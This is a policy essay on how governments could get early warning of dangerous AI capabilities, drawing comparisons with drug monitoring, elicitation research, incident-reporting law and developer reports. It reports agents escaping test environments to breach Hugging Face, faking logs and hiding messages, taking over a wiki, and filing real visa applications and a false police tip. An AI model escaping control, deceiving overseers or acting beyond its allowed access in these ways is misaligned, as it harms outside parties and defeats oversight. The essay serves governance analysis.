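The incentives also change when the capability is dangerous. OpenAI wanted a high score on a puzzle test, so its staff looked for whatever was holding the model back. A company that fears restrictions has no such reason to find out why its model did badly at designing a weapon.

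### How much computing time changes the result

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. One part of it is the computing time that a model gets during a test. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK institute, measured how much this time matters, counting it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five difficult tests, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

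The researchers gave the models far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a conversation grew too long, a model summarised it and carried on. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it had to judge for itself.

Raising the token limit from 64,000 to 5 million increased scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, by an average of 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the gains varied widely and the sample had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling an already high limit added 0.3 points. Scores on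 HealthBench, a medical test, also barely changed.

The cybersecurity results matter most for an early warning system. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with more. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a test that keeps the same small limit every year may miss a growing share of what models can do.

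These gains are a minimum, because the researchers deliberately used simple methods and did not build special tools for each test. But the scoring was generous in one respect, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later gave a different one. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests, and most sharply on HealthBench. This matters less for hacking than for medical advice, because a hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, while a patient can't easily tell which of a dozen diagnoses is correct.

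Testers can't allow for all this by adding a few points to every score, because the effect differs so much between tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a test of attacking computer systems, rose with the money and tokens spent on each attempt. On BOTS v1, a test of defending them, higher spending brought no meaningful improvement. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a cheap test could badly underestimate a model's value to attackers while giving a fair picture of its value to defenders.

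Models may also act differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Listing hazards before they appear

Drug researchers have an advantage that has nothing to do with testing. They can write down many possible drugs before anyone makes them.

Scientific American's *How AI Could Prevent the Development of New Illicit Drugs* describes how David Wishart, Michael Skinnider and colleagues used a neural network called DarkNPS to generate 8.9 million structures that chemists might produce by altering known drugs. They trained it on the just over 1,700 entries then in HighResNPS, a database of designer drugs that chemists at the University of Copenhagen maintain. The network learned which atoms and bonds tend to go together, much as a language model learns which word is likely to come next.

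Wishart's team had a tiny training set. Researchers usually want more than 500,000 chemicals to train a model of this kind, according to *Critical review on in silico methods for structural annotation of chemicals*, so the team had to find a way to make its data effectively larger. The method still worked, as 93% of the 189 entries later added to the Copenhagen database were on the list.

The list was good at including future drugs, but it contained about 50,000 structures for every later drug it matched, so it didn't help anyone pick them out. It also didn't show what any of the structures would do to a person. Alex Krotulski, who manages a US programme for spotting new drugs, thought it would work for small changes to known drugs but less well for larger ones, such as isotonitazene, a powerful opioid with a structure quite unlike fentanyl's. The list may be most useful for identification.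 A laboratory with an unknown powder and no reference standard could search it for a match, which Wishart said might take minutes instead of months.

Some researchers have found a way to list the capabilities of systems much simpler than current AI models. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) presents a method that infers what an agent can do from observations of its behavior. Given unlimited observations, the method will, with probability 1, discover every capability that can be expressed in a vocabulary fixed in advance, with terms such as "the door is open" or "the robot has the key". If the vocabulary has no term for a window, the method cannot identify that the robot can climb through one. The proof also assumes that actions have predictable results.

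Chemistry has a suitable vocabulary, since every molecule consists of known elements joined according to known rules. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for the tasks that a person might give to a general-purpose AI model. Wishart's team could check its list against 189 new drugs because two chemical structures either match or don't. A language model could easily write out ten million AI tasks, but that list would be hard to check, because vague entries would match nearly everything and precise ones almost nothing. If the list included "find a flaw in a web browser", and a new model broke into a browser by combining four bugs that each looked harmless, it would be unclear whether the list had predicted that.

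Even a good list of capabilities would be expensive to use, because testers would have to check each new model against each capability on it. One run of GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. In drug monitoring, by contrast, once a chemist has identified cychlorphine, other laboratories don't have to discover its structure again.

Lists could still work in narrow fields where experts know the steps involved. The UK institute divides one of its simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, into 32 milestones and records how many a model reaches. This measures progress along a known route, so it would pick up the AI equivalent of a small change to fentanyl but probably miss the equivalent of isotonitazene.

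### Drugs are less tidy than they look

The contrast with chemistry is easy to overstate. Officials can identify a drug by its chemical structure, but much of the danger depends on other things. Carfentanil is chemically close to fentanyl but far stronger. A drug may do little harm in a small dose and kill in a larger one. Mixtures make the danger even harder to judge, as they did in most of the cychlorphine deaths.

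The boundaries between drugs can also be hard to draw. *Characterization of new psychoactive substances by integrating benchtop NMR to multi‐technique databases* explains that new drugs come in families of similar molecules, many of them slightly altered medicines. A law that covers a whole family therefore has to define where the family ends. Drugs from different families can also have much the same effect, as fentanyl and isotonitazene do.

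Drug officials also deal with dispositions, such as toxicity, which depends on the dose and the person. But they can attach their findings to something fixed, the substance itself. Seizures, deaths and laboratory results that involve cychlorphine all go into the same file, even when experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

An AI capability needs only a definition that two institutes would apply in the same way, so that their findings belong in the same file. It doesn't need to exist in nature as a molecule does.

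### A definition for finding software flaws

"Able to exploit software flaws" is too vague to define a capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one test of this ability, ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A government could be told that the model always succeeds or that it usually fails, depending only on the task chosen.

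A usable definition has to fix the task, the threshold and the test setup. The following one is only an illustration, with some of its numbers borrowed from McFadyen and colleagues:

- The task is to break into a widely used program running on an isolated computer. The model receives the program's source code. It must find a flaw that was not public when its training ended, and use it to read a file that it has no permission to read.
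- The model passes if it succeeds in at least two of five separate attempts on at least ten of fifty programs.
- Each attempt allows 50 million tokens, a command line and immediate notice of success. Testers use both a standard harness and the developer's own, and count the better result.

Each part of the definition prevents a dispute. A computer can check whether the model has read the file, so nobody has to judge whether a flaw is serious. Using two harnesses avoids the problem with ARC-AGI-3. Requiring two successes stops a single lucky attempt from counting.

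It also lets some dangerous models pass as safe. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of breaking into a particular program each time it tries. Its chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.08

so testers would usually record a failure. But a criminal could try fifty times, and the chance of at least one success would then be

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

For someone who needs to get in only once, this model is nearly as good as one that works every time. Testers could allow fifty attempts and count a single success as a pass, but the test would cost ten times as much.

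The token limit creates a similar problem. All ten models in the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a model that fails this test might pass with 100 million. The testers could report only that the model failed under the stated conditions, not that it lacked the capability. The threshold of ten programs is also arbitrary, and a model that broke into nine would still be dangerous.

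The definition is still useful because two institutes could follow it, compare their results and find out why they differed. They could also change the numbers later, as long as they kept the old results separate from the new ones.

### Tests as reference standards

A fixed test could serve some of the same purposes as a chemist's reference standard. Chemists run a known sample and an unknown one on the same instrument, so that any quirk of the instrument affects both. Institutes could similarly run a reference model and a new model on the same test. The reference model would need to be open-weight so that each institute could keep an identical copy. If it scored 30% in London and 12% in Washington, the two institutes would know that their setups differed before they debated the new model's results.

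Testing the harness with a reference model would catch crude mistakes such as a missing tool or a wrong time limit. It might not catch a harness that suits one model and handicaps another, as ARC Prize's standard harness appears to have done. A reference model that never relied on hidden reasoning would have scored the same whether or not the harness discarded it.

AI tests also become less useful over time, whereas a pure sample of 2-MMC identifies the drug as well today as it did in 2014. Once models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which of them is better, and ARC Prize already plans to replace ARC-AGI-3 with a new test in early 2027, according to Faisal. A test can also fail because its answers have leaked into training data. The illustrative test for software flaws would become outdated especially quickly, because the institutes would have to tell the programs' makers about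 any new flaws that the models found. Once the makers published the fixes, the next generation of models could learn about the flaws in training.

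## Incident reports as a source of warning

A model can fail a test because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A real incident, such as a model breaking into a company's network, shows that the model has the capability, regardless of how it was tested. For a government that wants early warning, the difficulty is hearing about such incidents, and hearing about them before one does serious damage.

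### Incidents, near misses, hazards and capabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A hazard is any circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Suppose a model can break into computers. That is a capability, even if the model never uses it. If its developer tests it on a machine with a faulty barrier to the internet, that creates a hazard. If the model gets through the barrier but an engineer shuts it down a minute later, that is a near miss. If it reaches a hospital's patient records, that is an incident. Earlier warnings are more useful, but outsiders can rarely see the early stages.

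Reporting schemes differ in what they cover. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary US hub that would accept reports of confirmed harm, situations likely to cause harm, and dangerous capabilities. The laws now in force mostly cover only confirmed harm.

### Databases built from the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to pick out relevant stories from the world's news. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. The public submits cases to it, usually with a link to a news story, and editors check them. The cases include facial recognition systems that led police to the wrong person and trading software that disrupted a market.

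Croxton and colleagues thought these cases were probably a small fraction of the total. They also complained that the OECD lacked a proper way to sort incidents by type, and concluded that both databases were better for making companies publicly accountable than for informing a government. Either database may have improved its sorting since 2024, but better sorting wouldn't add the missing cases.

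Journalists can report only what somebody tells them or what leaves visible traces. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the agents, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

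A database that relies on the news could have recorded both cases, but only weeks or months late, and it would miss any similar case that stayed inside a company. A rise in its monthly count might also just mean that more journalists were looking.

### Seizures and poisonings

The drug early warning system has better sources than the news. A poisoning corresponds to an AI incident, since someone has already been harmed. A seizure is more like a near miss, because police intercept the drug before it reaches the buyer. The EUDA counts both, and the EU can act largely on the basis of seizures, as it did with 4-BMC.

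Police also have no reason to keep a seizure quiet, since the drug belongs to someone else, but an AI developer may want to keep a near miss quiet because it would be reporting on itself.

The other advantage of drug monitoring is that a chemist can identify a powder in a laboratory without the seller's help. A company that suffers a break-in may know that an intruder got in but not whether it was a person or an AI agent, let alone which version of which model. The records that would show this are usually on the AI developer's computers.

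### What companies must report

In the EU, the reporting duty falls on providers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and describe possible corrective measures. The same flexible wording applies to national reports on new drugs.

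The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on its results. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

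A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines that the Act lacks. Companies that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

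A separate part of the Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Commission's draft guidance on that duty lists early warning for the authorities among its purposes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). That purpose seems at odds with the definition of a serious incident, which requires the harm to have happened already.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or an injury, either because someone tampered with or stole a model's parameters or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round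 controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A large developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be short. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, lists only the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also send reports, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). O'Melveny says large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation and must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

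New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. The deadline applies only to events that meet this definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and reached the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and breached its systems.

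The public learned of this when OpenAI announced the breach that month. The company later let researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate under tight limits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem. They still found a good deal, including that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But their report could not establish what OpenAI knew in May or how it responded.

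At a legislative hearing in California on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The breach injured nobody, and no one has suggested that it caused close to a billion dollars in damage. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, given the faked logs. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but a stricter official might have argued that the exclusion didn't apply because OpenAI was testing hacking. The state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

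The office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

Europe did better. OpenAI notified the AI Office, and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests, also handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies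 had changed in response. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks, though officially it was still assessing the replies.

It is less clear that the law obliged OpenAI to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that even this breach was reportable, because it arguably led to none of the results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. The five-day deadline in the code of practice applies only to companies that have signed the code.

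The Act also may not cover unreleased models. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Next Web points out that the reporting duty applies once a provider has put a model on the market, and the Act exempts research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who said that the Act is "product legislation" and that this makes it hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models. The Commission holds that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. If that reading is rejected, companies could keep quiet about accidents in their internal tests, where several of the 2026 breakouts began.

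Companies already exercise a lot of discretion in reporting incidents. In May, OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about this incident. OpenAI did file one about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when.

### Visa forms on a live government site

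In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested had filed visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. It filed one application in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

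In another test, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic noticed in late September and contacted the police in early October. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the two months before Anthropic noticed would not have counted toward it even if the law had applied. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

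In both cases, a model went beyond its instructions and its developer was slow to notice. These were failures of control, but they don't show an alarming capability, since any competent model can fill in a form. The Hugging Face breach showed both a failure of control and a dangerous ability. An early warning system has to separate the two, because a developer can fix an insecure test environment, but the ability to hack will still be there when someone steals the model or builds another like it.

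The White House reacted within days. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. No federal law clearly requires such reports, so for now the task force depends on companies to cooperate.

The day after Michael's appointment, CISA, the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, the practices use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so undermines its operator's restrictions or supervision. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes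 those whose main cause was an outsider tricking the agent. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can share information about both with the agencies. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a search for the root cause.

Applied to the two cases, the rules give very different answers:

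| Rule | Deadline | Hugging Face breach | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Without undue delay; five days for a cybersecurity breach under the code | Disputed, though OpenAI reported it | Probably not reportable |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Not reportable, according to state officials | Almost certainly not reportable |
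| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | A control incident | Very likely a control incident |

Only the federal practices clearly count an event as worth reporting even if it causes no outside harm, much as the drug system does with drug seizures. Companies are free to ignore these practices.

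### Kara's proposals

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara wrote a policy brief about these gaps for GovAI, an AI governance think tank. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, and several would bring AI reporting closer to the drug system.

Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change alone should remove the doubt about unreleased models. Kara also wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions. Together, these measures would partly fill the role of a forensic laboratory, because an investigator could establish which agent had acted, and how, without relying on the developer's account.

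Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require this today, which is why OpenAI could set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Developers would also have to plan fixes for what went wrong, and follow-up checks would establish whether they had made them. The lessons would go to the whole industry, much as a drug notification goes to the whole network. To encourage early and honest reports, Kara suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

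These measures would still leave much of the detection to developers. Better attribution might have helped the researchers who found the agents on the German wiki, but only after someone had looked at the wiki.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a larger gap. Developers can't observe what goes wrong when people run open-weight models on their own computers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it can miss cheaper models and the agents people build from them. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting across the whole supply chain. This would make it more like the European drug network, in which products are reported by people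 other than their makers.

### The case against reporting everything

If wider reporting counted every unauthorised step by every agent as a near miss, a large developer could file more reports than a regulator could review. In the Hugging Face case alone, about 1,200 agents found the secret message board. The US office that Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed would have had only 15 staff.

Officials can sort drug reports by substance, but there is no agreed way to sort AI incidents, and Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for reporting them. An official might have to read every report to find the ones that describe something new. But this looks manageable, since a handful of companies would send most of the reports, and they could report serious events at once and list minor ones in a monthly summary.

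Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. A company that expects a lawsuit will probably let its lawyers write the report, and they will include as little as they can.

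The EU makes it riskier for companies to report incidents by having the AI Office both receive the reports and enforce the law. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach and may now face a formal investigation and a fine. Other companies could conclude that it is safer not to report, at least when outsiders are unlikely to find out. They could also conclude the opposite from the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not report but the Commission learned about anyway.

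Croxton and colleagues propose sending incident reports to an agency that does not punish anyone. Their model is aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. They suggest that NIST could run a similar hub for AI for $10–25 million a year. People who report could remain anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff.

A voluntary, confidential system relies on companies' goodwill, so victims may hear of an incident late or never. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised. A better arrangement might split the report in two. Companies would have to disclose quickly that an incident had occurred, or face penalties, and would get legal protection for a fuller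 account of its causes.

### Warning before harm

The Hugging Face breach did some harm, but far less than the same ability could do to a hospital or a power company. The model mainly responsible had never been on sale, so in that respect the warning came earlier than a drug seizure usually does. Incidents can therefore reveal a dangerous capability before it does serious damage, and accidents during testing are the most promising source of such warnings. Current law covers these accidents least well, because its definitions mostly require death or damage and the EU's duties may apply only once a model is on the market.

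Even a perfect reporting law would reveal only some capabilities. An agent that is good at hacking may hack a real company while trying to finish a test. But a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen is unlikely to do so by accident, and the first incident might be an outbreak. To learn of that ability in time, a government needs to hear from someone who has deliberately tested for it.

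## Developers' reports on what their models can do

A developer's staff are usually best placed to run such tests because they have the model first, know how the company trained it, and can try it without its safeguards. A capability report is a developer's account to a public body of what a model can do, sent whether or not the model has done any harm.

The drug system has no equivalent to developers' reports. The makers of cychlorphine did not report its effects to the EUDA, so European officials had to learn about the drug from seized powder, used syringes and deaths. Frontier AI developers are much easier to find than the makers of new drugs. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text published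 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

### What governments gain

A company can report a dangerous capability before it sells the model, whereas police can seize a new drug only after someone has made it and usually mailed it.

Each company that signs the code must also write a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may be wrong, but the EUDA gets no forecasts from underground chemists.

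Developers can also provide much more than a sample. The Swedish laboratory that identified cychlorphine had less than a gram of powder and no information from the maker. Under the code, testers should get adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test.

A government also knows whom to hold responsible. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

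### The developer's conflict of interest

The drawback is that the company with the most to lose from the evidence also controls it. A dangerous test result could delay a launch or bring stricter rules, and the company chooses the tests, how hard to push the model and when to stop. Martino Lena argues that these decisions shape a model's safety profile, but that no one compels companies to disclose them as decisions. The EU code does require companies to describe how they ran and scored their tests, but it doesn't expressly require them to disclose which tests they considered and dropped.

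A company can write a reassuring report without lying, by testing its model with a poor setup and reporting the low score.

Bad news in a developer's report usually deserves more trust than good news, because a company has little to gain from inventing a danger that might keep its product off the market. However, an alarming result can also be good advertising. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that many people suspected hype when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but argues that the break-ins of summer 2026 showed the danger was real.

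### What developers have to report

The EU code sets the most detailed reporting duty. Before a company places a systemic-risk model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, the company must describe what the model can do, explain why it considers the risks acceptable, and state what would make that judgment wrong. It must also include all test results relevant to severe risks and compare what the model can do with its safeguards in place to what it can do at its full ability.

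The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. An official who reads them might notice that the model refused to answer or that its tools failed, which would not be obvious from a low score.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report, which needs to include only the company's reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the overall risks. The full test results could therefore arrive three weeks after the public gets the model.

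Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasoning, such as a near miss, new tools or an increase in the computing time a model can use. For their most capable models on the market, they must generally send an update at least every six months. Companies that haven't signed the code may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires two kinds of report, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its fuller requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain the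 redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The second report is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company must send it to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' public disclosures. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

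Many companies already published system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. SB 53 lets a company use a system card as its public report. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model, which makes a system card easier to challenge than a confidential report. But they can't repeat tests on a version the company never released, and a responsible company will leave out details that would help an attacker.

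The US government briefly imposed a broader reporting duty through President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to tell the government about plans to train such models, explain how they would reduce the hazards, and share the results of tests for biological, cyber and self-replication risks (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even while the order was in force, no company had to run a particular test or report a particular capability.

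| Report | Main contents | When | To whom | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Capabilities, test results and reasons for release | By release, with up to 15 business days' grace | The AI Office | The AI Office, with its own tests |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | The company's assessment of catastrophic risk | Usually every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody has a duty to audit it, but the Attorney General can sue over false statements |
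| System card or SB 53 public report | Summaries of tests and risks | By release under SB 53 | The public | Outside researchers, in part |
| 2023 executive order | Training plans and safety test results | From before training, until January 2025 | The US government | The order required no particular tests |

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that during this period a thief could steal the model, the company's own staff could misuse it, or it could speed up AI research until people can no longer keep track.

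If a company finished a model in January, used it for research until June and then released it, the EU Model Report would be due in June. California should receive a summary of the risks of internal use by about April, if the company has assessed them by then. The AI Office might have had a hint of the new model from reports on the company's earlier ones, since the code requires a general description of how the company plans to develop each model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

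If a company never releases a model, its Model Report might never be due, because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's staff noticed irregular activity in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, and let the training continue. OpenAI therefore had a possible warning sign before any outsider did, and it had no clear duty to report it.

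SB 53 covers internal use better than the EU code does, but California may not do much with what it learns. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and allows it to send them to the federal government. It has no such provisions for the internal-use summaries, which only officials with a specific need to know can see. By contrast, when a European drug focal point learns of a new opioid, it has to pass the information on.

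There are good reasons to keep the summaries secret, since criminals might use them to choose which model to steal. But California could keep them from the public and still share them with a few federal experts who can test the model.

### How complete the reports have been

Most of the evidence from 2025 on these reports is unfavorable. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" and said the public lacked information on subjects including testing before release.

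The frameworks also left some thresholds undefined. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic had yet to specify which capabilities would put a model in its next safety level, even though the company expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but not the scores that would lead it to act. An official couldn't have used either document to tell whether a new model had crossed one of these thresholds.

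These criticisms came before most of the current duties took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties.

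Constantin reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A complete Model Report would already cover outside evaluation, so the AI Office may have asked about it because some reports were missing or inadequate. It may also have asked only because some of the companies had not signed the code, or to check what it had received. The office was dissatisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after their models' break-ins. This is clearer evidence of incomplete disclosure, but it concerns incidents, and companies may disclose more about routine tests.

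*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post". OpenAI also notified the AI Office under the Act.

None of this measures how often companies leave a dangerous capability out of their reports. Finding out would require comparing a company's reports with its internal test records. California's first annual summaries, due from January 2027, won't help much. They will cover anonymised incidents and staff disclosures, but the law doesn't require them to cover internal-use assessments.

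Officials also need time to read the reports they receive. When the EU published the code in July 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office was so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted a forecasting unit and 100 staff in the AI safety unit. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Without people to compare reports from different companies, it could fail to notice that several describe the same new capability.

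### Checking the developer's account

The most direct safeguard is to have someone other than the developer test the model. The EU code requires companies to use independent outside evaluators and give them adequate time and access. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same tests. The evaluators can also keep control over whether to publish their findings.

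However, the company chooses its evaluators, who may worry about whether it will hire them again. It can also do without them if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, or if it considers the new model at least as safe as an earlier one, partly because the new model scores no higher on a set of quick tests. Quick tests are the kind most likely to miss a new ability, since they give a model little computing time and few tools.

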